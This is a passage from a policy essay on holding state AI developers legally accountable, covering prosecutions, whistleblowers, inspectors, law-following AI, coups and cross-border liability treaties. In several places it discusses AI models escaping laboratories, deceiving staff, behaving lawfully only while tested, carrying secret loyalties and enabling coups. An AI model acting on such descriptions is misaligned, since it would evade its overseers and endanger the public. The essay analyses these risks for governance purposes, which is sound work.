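Prosecuting individual officials might restrain a state developer, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to the Treasury. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers of mishandling hazardous waste while developing chemical weapons at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. They received only probation and community service, and an appeals court rejected their argument that federal employees were immune. Army lawyers used the case to warn other managers, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made them more careful.

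The Aberdeen managers had broken specific rules about storing and disposing of waste. Building an unsafe AI model is not in itself a federal crime, so Congress would have to create precise duties, such as a duty to run certain tests or to report an escape. Settling in advance who is responsible would also help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an Australian defence policy that requires a named "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI. Officers must document each transfer of that responsibility and cannot transfer it to the technology.

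Prosecutors may charge the wrong people, especially when the government controls the evidence. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two of its senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp. The shutdown system could briefly increase the reactor's power, a flaw that Soviet specialists knew about but had not properly explained to the operators. None of the designers went on trial. If a state AI model escaped, a government might similarly blame the engineer on duty and keep senior officials' decisions secret.

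In the United States, federal prosecutors also work for the president, who can pardon anyone for a federal crime. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents are largely immune from prosecution for official acts. Criminal law is therefore most useful against officials who act without the president's support.

### Staff who raise the alarm

Regulators, inspectors and courts depend on someone telling them where to look. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority hired an outside firm to interview workers in confidence at its almost complete Watts Bar nuclear plant. The workers raised thousands of concerns, many about faulty welding and poor record-keeping. The plant did not start producing electricity for sale until 1996.

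Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving staff and contractors of a state AI project a formal way to dissent. A representative could argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel from outside the dissenter's chain of command would have to resolve the disagreement. Its members would ideally have technical expertise in the subject. The law already protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. AI risks are often too uncertain to meet that test, so one proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

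An agency can get around these protections on secret work by withdrawing an employee's security clearance. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have mostly refused to review whether the withdrawal was justified. An employee who lost their clearance could no longer enter the laboratory, even if the law prohibited retaliation.

### Evaluators and foreign inspectors

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, could notice danger before anyone was hurt. The nearest precedent in a secret state laboratory is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee nuclear weapons plants. The board stations staff at several of them. The Department of Energy must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. Even so, after the board's staff had reported repeated breaches of the rules for preventing a plutonium chain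 reaction, the director of Los Alamos halted most work in the laboratory's plutonium building in June 2013. Some of that work did not resume for more than three years.

In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress had to restore it. A private evaluator at a state AI laboratory would be easier to exclude unless Congress had guaranteed its access by law. The evaluator might also commit a crime by publishing what it saw.

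A government has less control over foreign inspectors than over its own regulators and courts. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The inspections lasted 13 years, and the two governments destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. Neither government would have given its own citizens such access. Under an AI slowdown, a president could dismiss an American regulator or tell an American judge that a state laboratory's records were state secrets. If he withheld those records from Chinese inspectors, he would risk ending the agreement. A foreign government may therefore learn more about a state AI laboratory than any American court could.

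Foreign inspectors would be there to check the pace of development. If the laboratory kept to the agreed limits while its models wrongly cut off people's benefits, the inspectors would have no reason to object, and they would report to their own government rather than to the victims. A government can also decide that the agreement is no longer worth the intrusion. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume under the New START nuclear treaty.

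Inspectors might eventually rely on AI chips that report what they are computing, but using these chips to check the state could also increase its power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that such chips would presumably have to be in government and military data centres too. It also warns that a single government body that monitored everyone's chips could learn a great deal about companies and the population, and might gain control over which AI work goes ahead.

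### Safety features for a single state project

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a project under direct American control is the most detailed design for restraining a state AI developer from within. It draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper omits the number of experts, their names and the interview questions, so readers can judge its recommendations only by the reasoning and precedents it offers.

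It recommends seven features:

- **Reporting.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Urgent warnings would reach the president through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959, which cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
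- **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.
- **A board.** Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to refuse permission. The team would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe, before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions. The board could approve these steps only by a supermajority.
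- **Audit and risk estimates.** One team would check compliance with the safety rules. Another, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
- **Crisis planning.** A separate division would track foreign AI projects and plan for emergencies such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup by insiders.
- **Verification research.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, so that a slowdown remained possible.
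- **Limits on automated research.** The project would cap how much AI could speed up its own development. If research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

One advantage of state control is that a single project could apply one set of safety limits throughout, whereas a private developer may relax its rules if a less careful competitor is overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more powerful than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. The plan would therefore amount to a slowdown if officials followed it.

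It is doubtful that the board's members would say no if they thought China was close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse takes two nuclear bodies as models for appointing the board, and the president chooses the members of both, subject to Senate confirmation. Under the same process, a president in a hurry could choose board members who would say yes.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

All of these safeguards assume that people do the work and can object to it. A state developer would probably also use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the threat of prosecution restrains human subordinates, but no court can meaningfully punish an AI agent.

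Weil expects that governments' use of AI will need something like "law-following AI". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. The alternative is what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the user into trouble.

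They illustrate the problem with a prison. A warden punishes a prisoner for a disrespectful remark by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The state may be immune, but the prisoner can sue the warden personally, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, there is no warden to sue. The prisoner gets no compensation, because the medical staff are not to blame either if the agent deceived them.

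O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. They consider the constitution, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law the most important, and leave open how strictly agents should follow lesser rules. An agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before taking on a sensitive government job, much as people with criminal convictions are usually denied security clearances. Courts could cancel official orders issued by an agent that had not passed. The government could also buy chips that run only certified agents.

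More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at Cambridge in August 2025. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. They disagreed more about the proposal. Some worried that imposing duties on AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought that an agent with duties would also need some rights, such as the right to a lawyer, for a court to judge it fairly. Perfect obedience could also cause harm, because people tolerate many laws only on the understanding that they won't always be enforced. A military system that was too cautious about the law might refuse to fire on a lawful target and leave its own side's soldiers exposed.

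Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the more basic problem that training may reward a system for appearing to obey the law. A model that can tell when it is being tested might obey the law during tests and behave differently once deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot yet reliably make AI systems follow any set of constraints.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law an agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. Justice Department lawyers secretly approved the CIA's use of waterboarding in 2002, so an agent that deferred to the government's own lawyers would have gone along with it. A law-following agent would also obey unjust laws. In the 1850s, it would have returned people who had escaped from slavery to their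 owners. Law-following AI could stop officials from breaking the law, but it would do little to restrain a government that can change the law.

### Whoever commands the systems

State control also brings the political danger that a small group could use AI to take over the government. Lawsuits for damages were never designed to address this. A suit needs a plaintiff with a measurable loss and a court that can enforce its judgment, but after a takeover the loss would fall on everyone and the courts might no longer be independent.

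Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse orders that an AI system might carry out. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Within hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

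*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make coups possible even in established democracies, most likely by the leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. Leaders could replace human staff with AI loyal only to them. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, cyberattacks or weapons development. The paper recommends auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems with several institutions, and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier.

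A single nationalised project would make that last recommendation impossible to follow. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power by ending competition between Western projects and reducing the rest of the world's access to advanced AI. Forethought is unsure how well checks and balances could make up for this, or how much power a few private developers would hold anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the wider problem of concentrated power from the plan, apart from preparing for a coup by insiders.

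Many of the safeguards would also probably fail together, because the same president could dismiss the regulator and the inspector general, pardon the officials involved and have an agency withdraw a whistleblower's clearance. Congress, the courts and foreign governments are outside the president's control, so a law creating a state developer should give them direct access to the developer. For example, the law could require a congressional committee to give approval before the most capable models were used for policing or military operations inside the country.

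### Is a government more accountable than a company?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that private control is worse. Nationalisation would at least put the systems under elected officials, whom voters can remove, unlike a company's chief executive. Constitutional rights to free speech and privacy bind the American government but mostly do not bind private firms, and citizens can request federal records but not OpenAI's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could gain power over an elected government, either gradually, as officials came to depend on its systems for critical work, or through a deliberate coup in which a few people inside the company used those systems.

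The argument that voters could restrain a state developer is strong for AI that the public can see. If the developer's models wrongly refused people's benefit claims, newspapers would report it and ministers would have to answer for it. The argument is much weaker for secret research, because voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about, and much of the information they might request would be classified. Elections also come years apart, while an AI project could change hands or direction in a week.

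A government can use its police, courts and army against a company that misuses AI, as long as it has not become dependent on that company. If the state itself misuses AI, no one else in the country has more force than it does. This is a good reason to regulate private developers closely before nationalising them, and to keep at least two independent organisations capable of frontier work if the state does nationalise a developer.

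## Who answers for harm that crosses borders?

Foreigners injured by a private AI developer's models can sue the company. If a state has taken over the developer, they may have to sue that state, and courts often refuse to hear such cases, so their claims may depend on diplomacy. Unlike the state's own voters, they also cannot vote out the government that runs the developer.

### Suing a foreign company

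Suppose the model in the $10 billion accident also did $1 billion of damage to factories in Canada. If the developer is a private company in California, the factories' owners can sue it in California or in Canada.

An American judge may dismiss a foreign plaintiff's case if another country's courts seem better placed to hear it. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States, but in 1986 a New York judge dismissed their claims in favour of the Indian courts. The company settled in India in 1989 for $470 million. The Canadian owners would have a better chance of keeping their case in California, because the developer made its mistakes and keeps its records there.

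A Canadian court would probably hear the case too, but the owners might struggle to collect. Weil notes that a judgment is hard to enforce if the developer has few assets in the country where the injuries happened, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 partly does this, but the United States has signed and not ratified it. For physical damage, the convention generally requires that the harmful act took place in the country that issued the judgment. The developer acted in California, so a Canadian judgment would usually not qualify.

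It may also be unclear which company to sue. Tran describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. Patients who receive harmful advice can find the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe them anything.

### Suing a foreign state

If the United States had nationalised the developer, the Canadian owners could not sue in California under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes injuries suffered abroad. They could try suing the United States in Canada, which lifts a foreign state's immunity for property damage that occurs there. But Canadian courts could not seize the American embassy to satisfy the judgment, and no American court would order the Treasury to pay it.

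American victims of a foreign state developer have narrower rights to sue. Suppose a model escapes from a Chinese state laboratory and damages factories in Ohio. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (*Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States*, 2011) makes foreign states immune from American lawsuits unless an exception applies. It treats a company as part of the state if the state owns most of its shares. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge ownership as of the day the plaintiffs sue. A government could therefore give a developer a claim to immunity by nationalising it after an accident but before the victims sued.

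One exception covers commercial activity. Courts look at the nature of the activity and ignore its purpose, so a government that sells chatbot subscriptions is acting commercially even if its aim is to gain influence abroad. The exception can apply to acts outside the United States if they are connected with commercial activity and have a "direct effect" in the United States. The Ohio owners would argue that the laboratory was testing a product, as any private developer does. That argument might succeed if the laboratory planned to sell the model, but probably not if it was building a cyber weapon.

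Another exception covers injuries and property damage that a foreign state wrongfully causes in the United States, but courts have interpreted it to exclude most cyberattacks from abroad. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017). An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland, who used the name Kidane, said he opened an email attachment that installed FinSpy, a surveillance program sold only to governments. It allegedly recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. The court dismissed his case because the "entire tort" had to occur in the United States, and Ethiopia had formed its intent and sent the program from elsewhere. The court distinguished a 1980 case in which Chilean agents had allegedly built, planted and detonated a car bomb in Washington.

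The Ohio owners might compare the escaped model to the Chilean agents, since it did its damage on American computers. But the exception covers acts of a state and its officials or employees, so a court would probably focus on the staff in China who let the model escape. The exception also excludes discretionary functions and claims arising from deceit, and the deceit exclusion could bar claims by people whom a state's AI agent had tricked out of their savings.

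British courts have gone the other way. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain alleged that Bahrain had infected their laptops with FinSpy from abroad and caused them psychiatric injury. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the Court of Appeal thought it "artificial and unprincipled" to treat such an act as happening only abroad. CMS's *State immunity and remote cyber operations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court voted three to two in July 2026 to let the claims proceed to trial. Also in 2026, the High Court ruled for Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident who had sued Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phone. Lawfare notes that Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case by then, which may make it hard to collect any damages.

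The British exception covers death, personal injury and damage to tangible property. Factory owners in Birmingham could therefore use it against a Chinese state laboratory, but someone who lost only money from a bank account probably could not.

### When one government claims against another

The Canadian government could take up the factory owners' case itself. Under the Articles on State Responsibility (International Law Commission, 2001), a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Lawyers generally regard its articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

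Whether a laboratory's conduct is attributed to the state depends heavily on how the state controls it. A government laboratory is an organ of the state, so anything its staff do in their official capacity counts as the state's own act, even if they disobey orders. The International Law Commission's commentary cites the case of two Mexican officers who shot a Frenchman named Caire after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their position as officers.

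A private company's conduct is attributable to a state only if the company was following the state's instructions, or if the state directed or controlled the specific operation that caused the harm. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan contras did, although it had funded and supported them. State ownership of a company alone is not enough either. The state must have given the company public powers or used its control to bring about the particular result.

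If American officials had ordered a private developer to test its model with a live internet connection, Canada could attribute that decision to the United States. The United States might reply that the commentary excludes conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control", a description that fits an escaped model. Canada's better argument would be that the wrongful conduct was the test, which people were still directing.

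State control thus makes claims between governments easier and private lawsuits harder. The Canadian owners can take a private developer to court, but may be unable to attribute its mistakes to the US government. If the developer is a federal laboratory, they can easily attribute its mistakes to the government, but may have no useful court for their claim.

A state can also be responsible for failing to control a private company. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid a total of $428,000. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada could invoke a similar duty against the United States over AI, but it would have to show that the US government had failed to take reasonable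 care.

A slowdown treaty would create further obligations, but a laboratory could let a model escape without breaking a cap on computing power.

Victims have little control over a claim between governments. Their own government may decline to bring it, settle it cheaply or keep the money. There may also be no court to hear the claim, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Even so, victims' families sometimes get compensation this way when a lawsuit fails. American courts dismissed the families' suit over the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Iran took a case to the International Court, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 each, without accepting legal liability.

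### The satellite that fell on Canada

Governments can settle the rules on liability before an accident, as they did for spacecraft. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or sue in the launching state's courts first. A state is a launching state if the launch takes place from its territory, so the United States can be liable for a private company's rocket.

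The treaty sets no cap on compensation, which must be enough to restore the victim to their earlier position. But only governments can claim, normally within a year, and a launching state owes its own nationals nothing under the treaty. If talks haven't settled the claim after a year, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. Its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

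The main test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada. Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet government had not warned Canada of the satellite's return and was slow to answer questions about the reactor.

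Canadian teams searched and cleaned up until October, at a cost of about C$13.97 million. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the case, explains that Canada left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and 21% of the full cost. A Canadian spokesman told UPI (1981) that this was "the best deal we could get". The settlement did not expressly admit liability.

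This was an easy case in most respects. Nobody died, the Soviet Union admitted that the debris was its own, and one piece had Cyrillic lettering. Canada still waited more than three years for partial payment. An escaped AI model might leave no such evidence of its origin, and the losses could be a thousand times larger.

### One operator for each nuclear accident

The nuclear liability conventions let injured people claim compensation themselves. Western European governments agreed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 offered similar rules to the rest of the world. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable, without proof of fault, so victims do not have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier made the mistake. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear every claim, including those from foreigners.

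This system was designed to work with state-owned plants. Under both conventions, a government sued as an operator cannot plead immunity in the court that hears the claim, although it can still resist seizure of its property. A similar rule for AI would remove the main obstacle that nationalisation creates.

These advantages come with a limit on compensation. Tran describes three layers under the Paris system, with at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. The total is €1.5 billion, and the operator of the Fukushima plant has paid out roughly forty times that amount. The Paris Convention generally gives people ten years to claim for property damage and, under later amendments, thirty years for personal injury.

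Channelling also protects companies that may have been at fault. Germany and Austria objected to this when governments drafted the Paris Convention. Tran doubts that anyone could choose the right party to bear all the liability for AI, because a small firm that adapts a model may be unable to pay and its contribution may be hard to separate from the developer's. Nationalisation makes the choice easier, at least for accidents inside the developer's own laboratory, because the state is then both the operator and the party best able to pay.

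None of this helps if the responsible state stays outside the treaty. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. It paid no compensation to other countries, and none brought a formal claim. West Germany, Sweden and Britain compensated their own farmers instead.

### A liability clause for a slowdown treaty

Tran's recommendations for AI compensation include sharing the risk between countries. A slowdown treaty would be a natural place to settle the details, since its members would already be counting each other's chips and inspecting each other's laboratories. Its compensation clause could combine features of the space and nuclear treaties.

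| | Space treaty | Nuclear conventions | Possible slowdown clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No proof of fault for damage on the ground | No proof of fault | No proof of fault |
| Who pays | Launching state | Operator, with public money behind it | State where the developer works, then all members |
| Who can claim | Governments | Injured people | Injured people, with their government's help |
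| Limit | None | Fixed amounts | $50 billion, unless the state broke the treaty |
| Forum | Diplomacy, then a commission | Courts where the accident happened | Standing commission with binding awards |
| Proof | Origin of the object and the damage | Accident and damage | Inspection records and the damage |

The state should be liable whether or not it owns the developer. Otherwise a government could avoid paying by keeping its control informal, and victims would have to argue about which official ordered what. The state could recover the money from a private developer afterwards.

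Governments would probably decide whether to sign based on the cap. Suppose the responsible state paid the first $20 billion and all members shared the next $30 billion in proportion to their computing power. A country with 20% of that computing power would owe up to $6 billion for a rival's accident. That would give it a financial reason to care about the rival's safety, but its legislators might well refuse to pay for someone else's mistake. Removing the cap for a state that broke the treaty would give governments another reason to keep to the slowdown.

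A standing commission could handle far more claims than diplomats can. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission processed about 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion, which Iraq finished paying in 2022 out of its oil revenue. But Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council could impose the scheme on it. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so they would have to accept the commission in advance. They could also pay into a fund that neither controlled.

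Inspection records would help most with proof. Inspectors could register a digital fingerprint of each frontier model, and the commission could compare it with that of any copy recovered from damaged computers. An altered copy would not match, so the commission would also need test logs. It could keep the logs confidential and publish only its findings on which laboratory the model came from and what damage it did.

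A government might hide its laboratory's logs to avoid liability. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, over mines that struck British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more on indirect evidence when the other state controlled the territory where the harm occurred. A treaty could go further and, like the domestic compensation scheme, count withheld records against the laboratory. Governments might still agree only to less intrusive inspections if the results could cost them billions. If inspections and compensation conflicted, inspections would matter more to the slowdown.

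### A project run by several governments

Victims would find it hardest to recover damages from a joint project, because the organisation might have its own immunity and its members might each deny responsibility. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one such project, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. If governments gave it the status of an international organisation, its founding treaty could make it immune from suit in national courts.

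The United Nations has this kind of immunity. In October 2010 peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but in 2016 an appeals court held that the United Nations was immune, even though it had not given them another way to settle their claims, as its treaty calls for.

Other organisations have less protection in the United States. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private business, lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers said that the plant had polluted their air and water, and that the corporation had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions. Lower courts considered the corporation absolutely immune, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). A 1945 law gives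 international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, and the Court held that this means the immunity governments have today, which has an exception for commercial activity.

The villagers still lost, because lower courts then dismissed their case on the ground that the conduct central to it had taken place in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. A joint AI project based outside the United States could make the same argument, though it might not need to if its founding treaty gave it broad immunity.

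Victims may not be able to recover compensation from the member governments either. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985 after trying to support the price of tin, its creditors sued its members. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the members were not liable for its debts.

The Space Liability Convention solves this problem. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention causes damage, the claimant must first ask the organisation to pay. If the organisation has not paid after six months, the claimant can demand the whole sum from any member state that has joined the convention. Under the same rule, Canada could collect the full $1 billion from the richest member of a joint AI project and leave the members to divide the cost among themselves. Governments would be more likely to accept that rule while negotiating the project than after its first accident.
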